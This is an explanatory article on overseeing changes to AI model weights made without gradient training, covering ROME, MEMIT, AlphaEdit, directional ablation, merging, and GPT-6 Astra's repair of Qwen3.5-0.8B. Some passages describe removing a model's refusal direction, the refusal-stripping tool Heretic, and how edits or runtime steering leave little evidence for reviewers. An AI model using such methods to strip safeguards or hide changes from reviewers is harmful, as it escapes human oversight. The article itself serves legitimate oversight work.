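# Oversight of AI model weight changes made without gradient training

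## What is a weight change without gradient training, and what evidence does it fail to leave?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a large collection of stored numbers, its weights. Developers normally set these numbers by training, an automated process that runs for hours or months and produces measurements along the way. But the weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with write access can change them in other ways, such as by calculating new values from a formula, averaging two files, rounding the numbers to save space, or having an AI system rewrite some of them. Such a change, called a weight edit, can take seconds and can alter the facts a model gives, the requests it refuses and how well it solves problems. Oversight of weight edits is about how an AI company can know that an edit took place, who made it and what it did to the model, when edits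 leave few of the records that training produces.

### Weights, checkpoints and gradient training

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that these weights hold the model's knowledge and process its inputs. The model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each layer of the network multiplies those vectors by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. If x is the vector going in and W is the matrix, the vector coming out is Wx, and each of its entries is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) describes a language model that has 48 layers and works with vectors of 6,144 numbers. A square matrix that maps one such vector to another holds about 37.7 million weights. A checkpoint is a saved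 copy of all of a model's weights at one moment.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a study of a network that steers a tractor, compares each weight to a knob. An engineer chooses the design of the network, the training data and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An algorithm called an optimizer then turns all the knobs. At each step it runs the network on a batch of data, computes the loss L, and works out for every weight w the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. The full set of slopes is the gradient. In the simplest version of the method, each weight then moves a little against its slope:

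w′ = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. With a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Gradient training repeats this thousands of times or more. Because the slopes are slopes of the loss, the loss is available at every step with almost no extra work. Plotting it against the step number gives the loss curve.

A weight edit is any change to a checkpoint's weights made outside a gradient training run. The checkpoint before the edit is the parent, and the one after it is the edited checkpoint. The weight difference is the edited checkpoint's weights minus the parent's, number by number.

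Gradients can still play a part in preparing an edit. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out that some well-known editing methods use a short gradient search to find what a layer should output, then compute the new weights from that target and from statistics of the model's internal activity. The result is a weight edit because no optimizer updates the weights. The term *self-editing* can also refer to gradient training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training examples and instructions, which the paper calls self-edits, but fine-tuning (further gradient training of an existing model) changes the weights, and it has a loss like any other training run.

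### The kinds of weight edit

A closed-form edit is a weight change calculated directly from a formula. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, change facts that a language model has learned. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which means the change to a matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared such methods with training. By their count, full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples to change a single fact, and it changes every weight. ROME needs one example and changes one matrix, at most 1% of the weights, while MEMIT changes up to 3.4%. MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to change ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights. MEND takes less than 7 seconds, but it first requires training a second network to predict the changes. Some other methods called knowledge editing are not weight edits, because they keep new facts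 in a separate memory.

A behavior can depend on one direction in a model's vectors, a fixed pattern of numbers that is strongly present when the behavior occurs. Directional ablation subtracts that direction from the matrices that write it, so the layers containing those matrices no longer produce it. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) lists this technique among the established ways to change a model directly.

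Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints by averaging or other arithmetic. Teams that train models routinely do something similar. The open-source project Marin, for example, says in its retrospective on a model with 32 billion weights that it used a running average of the weights for evaluation. At each step, the new average was 0.995 times the old average plus 0.005 times the current weights.

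Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible codes from 65,536 to 16, so nearly every weight shifts slightly. Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes them to make the model smaller or faster. People who quantize or prune a model usually want it to behave as before and may not think of this as changing the model, but they are changing its weights and would have to measure the effect on its behavior.

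In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them without gradient training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics, and did not allow it to write training loops. Astra traced a fault that made the smaller model repeat itself, then changed 0.016% of the weights to fix it. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program to compute the new weights instead of writing them directly. The program p takes the old weights W and information I about the task, and returns W′ = p(W, I).

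Edits by AI systems can already replace training on narrow tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested four AI editors on six tasks, and the edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples. The edited models did worse when the wording of the questions changed, and when the editors could not make up further examples, only the strongest matched fine-tuning. Even so, a company can now add a behavior that once required training, and there will be no training run to review.

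### What a training run leaves behind

Marin 535B-A23B is a convenient example because its developers logged the training run in public. The Marin project started at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. The model has 535 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Its main training ended on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, or about 390,000 steps of 46.1 million tokens each. Dial published the loss at every logged step and marked where the team changed the data mixture or extended the length of text the model handles.

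Part of the record exists before training finishes. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. The team extrapolated the prediction from runs 300 times smaller. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the architecture, the data and the predicted loss are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes a catalogue of 152 data sources, with 25.25 trillion tokens before cleaning, that usually specifies the exact version of each source. Marin also releases checkpoints from the middle of its runs. For an earlier model with 8 billion weights, it saved a permanent full checkpoint every 20,000 steps.

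The run would also have left evidence outside the team's own files, even if nobody had kept a log, because somebody had to supply and pay for the chips and a whole team knew what they were for. The run had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days, or some 1.5 million chip-hours. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the weights, gradients and optimizer's working numbers for a model of this size at almost 8 tebibytes. One B200 chip has 185 gibibytes of memory, so these would need at least 44 chips before counting anything else. Hall gives the staff as ten full-time people and credits individuals by name for the training recipe, the data and the evaluations.

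Marin's developers also have a practical reason to log, because long runs go wrong. Before the launch, Dial looked through plots by hand and found that a calculation error made the measured size of the model's output matrix collapse in about one run in ten, and about one step in ten thousand. In the 32-billion-weight run, the training loss shifted near step 190,000 while the loss on held-out text stayed steady, which pointed to a fault in how the software shuffled the data. The same run scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the team traced this to test questions that had slipped into the training data. The team needed an evaluation and a data list to find that second fault, so a loss curve alone would give little protection even where one exists.

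### What a weight edit leaves behind

Someone who makes an edit in a few seconds has no such reason to keep records. The table lists the same kinds of evidence and separates those an edit cannot produce from those people could produce but tend to leave out.

| Evidence | What a weight edit usually leaves | Could it leave more? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Nothing | No; someone can measure the loss before and after, which gives two points |
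| Intermediate checkpoints | Nothing between the parent and the edited checkpoint | Not for a one-step edit; an editor who works in stages can save each stage |
| Data list | Nothing, or a handful of examples | Yes, if the edit used data; merging by simple averaging uses none |
| Configuration | A script or a typed command, easily lost | Yes |
| Scheduled evaluations | None, because there is no schedule | Yes; the tests used after training work on an edited checkpoint too |
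| Computing bill | Seconds or minutes, often on one machine | No |
| People involved | One person, or one AI system | Yes, if the company requires a reviewer |

Even a careful editor leaves no loss curve, because a formula computes the new weights directly from the old ones and there is no series of errors to plot. The missing computing bill may matter more for oversight, because a bill is evidence outside the control of the person changing the weights. An engineer who secretly trained a large model would have to hide the use of hundreds of chips, while one who edited a matrix would only have to hide a file write.

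Evaluations, logs and review depend on habit, and the Qwen edit shows how complete they can be. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the MIT researchers released every prompt and reply, all the code that Astra ran, and the evaluation behind each number. They audited all 1,125 of the model's turns to confirm that it had used only the tools each experiment allowed. They also published the edited model as an exact difference from the original, and an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, rebuilt it from the logs and repeated the evaluation. Researchers with a surprising result want other people to check it, but an engineer who patches a checkpoint for internal use has less to gain from writing anything down. The pressure to keep records is even weaker outside companies, where Youssef and colleagues found that model-sharing platforms do not verify whether an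 uploaded model came from the update its uploader describes.

A run as large as Marin's makes the gap look wider than it often is. One person can fine-tune a small model on one machine and switch off the logging. *Pramana* (2026), a project that fine-tunes a language model on a classical Indian system of logic, keeps loss curves, settings, random seeds and the code version with its checkpoints, but it does so by choice. Even at this scale, though, training software usually reports the loss as it runs, so training leaves a record unless the trainer prevents it, whereas an editor has to create one deliberately.

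A weight edit is much easier to oversee than a training run in one respect, because it is often small, exact and easy to repeat. Nobody is going to rerun 80 days of training on 768 chips to check Marin's account, and the result would not match exactly anyway. Held noted that owners sometimes withdraw data from the sources Marin uses, which makes the full dataset impossible to reproduce exactly. The Qwen edit, by contrast, changed 131,072 weights, or about 260 kilobytes at two bytes each. Two vectors of 6,144 numbers each fully describe a rank-one edit to a matrix of 37.7 million weights. Merging and quantization change nearly every weight, but a company that has kept the original files and the short script it used can normally repeat the edit and compare the results.

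The script is also worth keeping because it records the method of the edit, not just what changed in one checkpoint. When Li and colleagues reran one of their weight programs on independently trained networks, it computed a new edit that worked on each. Copying the fixed weight difference from one network to another did not reproduce the gain.

A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect. Takehi and colleagues found that after Astra's edit, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test roughly tripled. A company that decided how much to test an edit by counting the changed weights would have done almost no testing on this one.

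## How is a weight edit calculated?

A closed-form edit uses a formula to calculate new weights from a description of the wanted change. To repeat the calculation, a reviewer needs every input the editor used. The inputs differ by method, and published accounts sometimes leave one out.

### A matrix as a store of facts

The best-known formulas treat a weight matrix W as a store of vector pairs. Multiplying W by the first vector in a pair, the key k, returns the second, the value v = Wk. The matrix vkᵀ stores one pair, where kᵀ is k written as a row. For example, if v is (2, 3) and k is (1, 0), vkᵀ has the rows (2, 0) and (3, 0). Multiplying vkᵀ by an input x gives v times the number kᵀx, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of k and x and adding the results. If k has length 1, the input k returns exactly v, and any input at right angles to k returns zero. Adding up one such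 matrix for each pair gives a single matrix that stores them all.

This works cleanly only while the keys do not overlap. If two keys partly point the same way, looking up one also returns some of the other's value. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* reports a result consistent with this problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote science facts into the weights of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, the edited model answered questions less accurately than a plain keyword search over the same sentences.

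Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first matrix expands the input vector, a simple function acts on each entry, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to the original length. Fact-editing methods change the second matrix. When the model reads "Space Needle", this matrix's input serves as the key, and its output carries properties of the Space Needle, such as its city.

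In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tested which parts of the language model GPT-2 XL help it recall facts. They gave it 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were the main source of this effect.

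### The rank-one edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a weight matrix W so that it returns a different output for one input vector, the key k. Suppose the current output Wk leads the model to place the Space Needle in Seattle, and the editor has found an output v that would lead it to answer Paris. Many matrices W′ satisfy W′k = v. ROME uses the one that least changes the outputs for typical inputs, which it summarizes with a matrix C, the sum of the products xxᵀ over a large sample of inputs x. The diagonal of C shows how large each entry of x tends to be, and the other positions show which entries tend to be large together.

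Write D for the weight difference W′ − W. For each sampled input, the edit changes the output by Dx. The aim is to make the sum of the squares of these changes as small as possible while keeping Dk = v − Wk. The slope of half that sum, with respect to the entries of D, is DC. By the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, the slope at the minimum must equal some column vector a times kᵀ:

DC = akᵀ

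Multiplying both sides on the right by C⁻¹, the matrix that undoes C, gives D = a(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, because C is symmetric. Putting this into the condition Dk = v − Wk gives a · ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) = v − Wk. The part in brackets is a single number, so it is possible to divide by it and find a. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k checks the result. The number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

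Meng and colleagues reach the same formula slightly differently, by assuming that training has already made W the best possible fit to the pairs it stores. Gradient training does not guarantee this, but the derivation above does not need the assumption.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For any other input x, the output changes by the vector v − Wk times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). Every change is therefore parallel to v − Wk, with a size that depends on x and can be large or zero.

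### An example with two numbers

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The editor wants the edited matrix to map the key k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1).

Take C to be the identity as well. Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1. The weight difference is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), so it has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the identity gives

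W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

written row by row. It returns (0, 1) for the key, as it should.

Now take C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its inverse is one third of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so C⁻¹k = (2/3, −1/3) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 2/3. Dividing gives the row (1, −1/2). The weight difference is now [[−1, 1/2], [1, −1/2]], and

W′ = [[0, 1/2], [1, 1/2]]

This matrix also returns (0, 1) for the key, but it treats other inputs differently.

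| Input | Output before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1/2, 3/2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |

Each result is the best one for its own C. C is the identity if the typical inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and [[2, 1], [1, 2]] if (1, 1) is also typical. Over all three inputs, the squared changes add up to 4 for the edit that used the identity and 3 for the edit that used [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Without (1, 1), the totals are 2 and 2.5, so the edit that used the identity does better.

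A reviewer needs the editor's C, as well as the parent matrix, the key and the value, to know which of these matrices to expect. If the reviewer used a different C, an honest edit would fail the comparison, and the reviewer could not tell the mismatch from tampering. This can easily happen. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the ROME formula without C, which amounts to setting C to the identity. A reviewer who used that formula to check a real ROME edit would get the wrong matrix.

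Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change a ROME edit, because the constant cancels, but everything else about C affects the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the second feed-forward matrix takes in 6,400 numbers and returns 1,600, so C is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix with about 41 million entries. The rank-one weight difference can be described with only 8,000 numbers.

### Where k, v and C come from

In a real model, the editor has to obtain all three by running it. To compute C, Meng and colleagues fed GPT-2 XL random articles from a copy of Wikipedia dated May 1, 2020, and collected 100,000 inputs to the matrix. They reused the same C for every edit.

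The key depends a little on the words before the subject, so they placed random text in front of the subject's name, recorded the input to the matrix each time, and averaged the results. The paper's main text says this step used 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix says it used 20 openings of either 5 or 10 tokens. The model generates this text at random, so a reviewer who wants to repeat the edit exactly needs the saved openings or the saved key as well as the published description.

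The short gradient search finds v. The editor runs the model with a trial vector in place of the matrix's output, measures how likely the model is to output "Paris", and adjusts the vector to make that more likely. A second term in the loss penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to keep its concept of the subject stable. The search runs for at most 20 steps and changes only the trial vector. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

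An editor could save the loss from these 20 steps, which would be useful for checking whether the search found a good v. The loss would provide little information about the edited model, because the search ends before the weights change.

The key represents the subject, so ROME edits work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in", a question whose subject is Paris produces a different key, so the edit is unlikely to affect the answer, and changing both directions takes two edits.

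### Many facts at once

MEMIT extends the calculation to thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* because applying ROME repeatedly damages the model. In their tests on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, ROME did well up to about ten facts but was getting worse at 32.

Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the wanted values as the columns of V. The gaps are the columns of R = V − WK. ROME insists on an exact match for its one fact. MEMIT instead adds up the squared changes on typical inputs and the squared errors on the new facts, and minimizes the total. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents this as the main difference between the two methods. The solution is

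D = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of xxᵀ over typical inputs, multiplied by a number λ that the editor chooses. A larger λ protects old behavior more and writes the new facts less firmly.

For a single fact, the MEMIT edit is the ROME edit multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the two-number example, if C₀ is the identity, q is 1 and the edit moves the output halfway to v, so W′k is (1/2, 1/2). If C₀ is three times the identity, q is 1/3 and W′k is (3/4, 1/4). The scale of C therefore changes every number in a MEMIT edit, although it made no difference to ROME. Because W′k usually does not equal v after a MEMIT edit, a reviewer cannot test the edit by checking whether the two are equal.

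Editors vary these choices. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical λ. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model, took its typical inputs from Wikitext, a different collection of text, and edited the LLaMA model with 16-bit numbers. Two edits for the same list of facts, both called MEMIT, could therefore differ in every weight they change.

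MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. For each fact, a gradient search finds the vector that the last of these layers should output. The method then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap between the last layer's current output and that vector. The method runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, closes a fifth of it by editing the next layer, and continues this way until the last layer's edit closes the rest. Each layer's edit depends on the ones below it, so anyone repeating the calculation has to follow the same order.

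This is slower than a single ROME edit. Writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 7.4 hours, mostly because the code searched for each fact's target separately. The usual measure of success is how often the edited model gives the new answer. On a set of 10,000 real-world facts, it did so 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

### Staying out of directions that other inputs use

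ROME and MEMIT keep disturbance low on average, while Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out for a chosen set of inputs. They start from the same kind of summary, C, built from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and find the eigenvectors of C. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how large the sampled inputs' components are in that direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, no sampled input has any component in that direction.

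AlphaEdit collects these unused directions into a matrix P, called a projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and deletes the rest. For every sampled input x, Px = 0. If the weight difference has the form DP, then

(W + DP)x = Wx

and the edit leaves the output exactly as it was, however large D is. The editor can then choose D to fit the new facts without weighing them against the sampled ones. The formula is

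DP = RKᵀP(K₀K₀ᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₀ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new facts do not overwrite them, and the identity I keeps the change from growing too large.

Suppose all the sampled inputs are multiples of (0, 1). The unused direction is then (1, 0), and P = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. With no earlier edits, the key (1, 0) now returns (1/2, 1/2), because the term I halves the edit, and (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). If instead C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so there is no unused direction, P is zero, and AlphaEdit cannot change the weights.

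Real models are closer to this second case than the theory assumes, because eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero. Fang and colleagues count any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, so sampled inputs have small components in the edited directions. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment on Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and got almost the same results. After 2,000 edits, the model favored the new answer in 99% of cases. But on questions about related subjects, which the edits should not have affected, it favored the correct answer 69% of the time, down from 89% before editing. They continued to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 but fell after about 5,000. The proof is sound for the inputs it covers, but a company could not use it in place of testing the edited model.

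### Removing a direction

Directional ablation targets a behavior rather than a particular fact. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on one direction in its internal vectors. The arithmetic for removing a direction is the same regardless of the behavior associated with it.

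The direction comes from two averages. The editor records the model's internal vectors on prompts that bring out the behavior and on prompts that do not, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1. This gives r. No step uses a gradient. The edit to a matrix W is

W′ = W − rrᵀW

The row rᵀW measures how strongly each column of W points along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Take W to be the identity again and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then rrᵀW has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and

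W′ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

Before the edit, the input (1, 0) produced the output (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along r. It now produces (0.64, −0.48), whose component along r is 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. The input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r, produces (0.8, −0.6) both before and after the edit.

Editing one matrix would achieve little, because the others could still write along r. Every layer of a Transformer adds its output to one running vector, the residual stream. The editor therefore applies the formula to every matrix that writes to this stream: the embeddings that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output matrices of each layer's attention block (which moves information between tokens) and feed-forward block. Some models split the feed-forward block into many parallel "experts". In one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, *Where Do Reasoning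 Models Refuse?* (2025) edited each expert's matrix separately, with the same r throughout.

The edit cannot be undone from r and the edited matrix W′ alone, because many different matrices become the same W′ once their component along r is removed. To recover W, the company needs the parent checkpoint or the saved row rᵀW for each matrix. An engineer can also get the same behavior without editing the weights, by subtracting the component along r from the model's internal vectors as it runs. The checkpoint then stays the same, so comparing weights would not reveal the change.

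### Averaging and adding weight differences

Merging combines whole checkpoints using simple arithmetic, such as averaging their weights. Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 2), and two teams fine-tune it separately, producing A = (1.2, 2) and B = (1, 1.6). The average of A and B is (1.1, 1.8). *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gives a better model than picking the best one, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single version.

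It is also possible to work with the weight differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent a task vector, τ, and compute new weights as

θ′ = θ + λτ

where θ stands for all the weights of the model and λ is a number the editor picks by testing several values on held-out data. In the example, A has the difference (0.2, 0) and B has (0, −0.4). Adding both to the parent gives (1.2, 1.6), and adding half of each gives the average again. Subtracting A's difference gives (0.8, 2), a model that should be worse at whatever A learned.

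Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. When they added the weight changes from two image-classification tasks, the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. With all eight tasks they studied, it kept 91.2%.

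Averaging can also fail completely, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. For example, in one small network, unit 1 carries the input x, unit 2 carries the input y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In another, unit 1 carries y, unit 2 carries x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both compute x − y. Averaging their weights produces a network in which each unit carries half of x plus half of y and both output weights are zero, so it returns 0 for every input.

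Merging models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually avoids this problem, since fine-tuning tends to leave each unit in its old role. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting point the most important condition for merging to work. They also show that, under some assumptions about how smooth the loss is, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most an amount that grows with the square of the distance between their weights. A company can measure that distance before merging the models.

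The arithmetic needs no gradients, but it uses checkpoints produced by gradient training, which may have happened elsewhere. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face and tried adding each one's difference to their own models. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. Even a script that records the merge perfectly would not show how other people trained those checkpoints.

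### What each method leaves in the weight difference

The methods differ considerably in how much of a model they change. The table compares them on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.56 billion weights. The share of weights each method changes follows from the sizes of the model's matrices.

| Method | Use of gradients | Matrices changed | Rank of the difference in each matrix | Share of the model's weights in those matrices |
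|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | A search for v, up to 20 steps | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| MEMIT | A search for each fact's target, 20 steps | 5 | At most the number of facts | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | The same as MEMIT | 5 | At most the number of facts, or of unused directions if that is smaller | 3.3% |
| Direction removal | None | 98 | 1 | 45% |
| Merging | None in the merge; training produced the ingredients | All | Usually as high as the matrix allows | Nearly all |

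Rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the difference. It cannot exceed the length of the matrix's shorter side, which is 1,600 here. By this measure, a MEMIT edit with several thousand facts may therefore look no simpler than ordinary fine-tuning.

The share of weights that an edit changes depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT stay within the maximum shares that Youssef and colleagues give for them. In GPT-J, however, the six matrices that MEMIT changes hold about 403 million weights, or 6.7% of the total, which is about twice the maximum given for MEMIT.

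The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much a reviewer has to store or check. Direction removal changes 45% of GPT-2 XL's weights, but anyone with the parent model can reproduce the edit from r, a list of 1,600 numbers. ROME changes far fewer weights, but reproducing its edit takes 8,000 numbers. An AI system that chooses individual weights, as GPT-6 Astra did when it repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, need not leave any of the patterns in the table.

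The size of the changes is separate from their number. For ROME, the size grows with the gap v − Wk, so an edit that requires a very different output changes the weights more. It also depends on C. In the two-number example, the squared entries of the difference add up to 2 when C is the identity and to 2.5 when C is the other matrix. For direction removal, the size depends on how strongly the matrix originally wrote along r. For an added task vector, it is λ times the size of τ.

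Checkpoints often store weights in 16 bits, and one common 16-bit format has no number between 1 and about 1.001. Saving an edited checkpoint rounds each new weight to the nearest available number, so very small changes are lost. Subtracting the parent's weights from the saved ones then gives a rank-one matrix plus rounding errors, so a reviewer who repeats the edit should round in the same way or allow a small tolerance.

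When a matrix has been edited several times, the total difference also doesn't show which changes came from which edit. After 50 ROME edits, that difference can have a rank of up to 50. The order of the edits matters too, because each one starts from the matrix that the last one produced. If two keys overlap, only the later edit is sure to return its value exactly. To repeat the series, a company needs every key and value in order, or a saved copy of the matrix after each step.

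All of these marks show up when a reviewer subtracts the parent from the edited checkpoint. They can be much fainter when the reviewer has only the edited checkpoint. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split ROME-edited matrices into rank-one parts and compared the strongest part with the edit. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and only 0.20 in Llama 3.

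## Who makes weight edits today, and can AI systems make them?

Most weight edits are routine. Marin's developers averaged weights for evaluation, and people who run models on laptops usually use quantized copies because the full versions do not fit in memory. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes using a 17-gigabyte copy from a community account on Hugging Face. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 27 billion weights would take up 54 gigabytes, so this copy stores about five bits per weight.

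Other people edit models to change what the models will do. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) mentions Heretic, an open-source tool that removes a model's refusals by directional ablation. Its users do not have to work out the calculation themselves. Honnibal (2026) writes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that machine learning engineers write short programs that analyse or even modify weights "all the time".

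In all these cases, a person, or a tool that a person built, determines how to change the weights. In November 2026, the MIT study that introduced weight-space programming tested whether an AI system could do this itself.

### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model in the study's best-known experiment, has a "thinking" mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode it often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Its developers warn about these loops in the model card, the description they publish with the model.

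Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra practice problems in mathematics, a Python session with the small model's weights loaded, and a budget of 10, 25 or 50 forward passes. Each forward pass ran the small model on one batch, which could contain hundreds of problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt listed looping as a possible problem but included no instructions for fixing it.

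In the practice runs, 85 of the first 96 answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra then wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one repetitive text and one non-repetitive text, and used them to find a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with repetition. It found that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 were adding this direction to those vectors, and it subtracted the direction from 131,072 of the blocks' weights. The arithmetic is close to directional ablation, but applied to a much smaller part of the model.

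Applying such an edit takes moments, but Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the most successful attempt to find one lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage. Astra took 158 conversational turns and ran Python 80 times.

The results depended heavily on the attempt. IFEval is the instruction-following test.

| Measure | Unedited | 10 passes | 25 passes | 50 passes |
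|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 33.1% |
| IFEval score | 21.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% | 62.3% |

The 50-pass edit also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.8% to 67.1% when the model began to finish its answers. But the IFEval score did not rise steadily with the budget, since the 25-pass edit did worse than the 10-pass edit. Maier notes that the researchers ran Astra only once at each budget, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The jump at 50 passes could come from the larger budget, a lucky run, or both.

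Takehi and colleagues also had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers reached the limit before editing. The best edit raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, but Astra reported the gain as "not established". This supports the researchers' explanation that fixing Qwen's loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

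### How much was the repair worth?

The sixfold gain depends on comparing the edited and unedited models in thinking mode, which Qwen's developers leave off by default. Jonathan Coletti repeated the comparison in both modes, and Novaknown reports the results. The edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.4% to 50.2% with thinking on, but lowered it from 45.8% to 43.6% with thinking off. GSM8K and IFEval scores also fell with thinking off, by 1.4 and 1.7 points, so the edit made the model slightly worse at its default settings.

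A GitHub user found much the same thing. With thinking off and the same token limit as in the MIT study, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 under the study's settings. The token limit also affected the score, which fell to 30.0% with a limit of 8,000.

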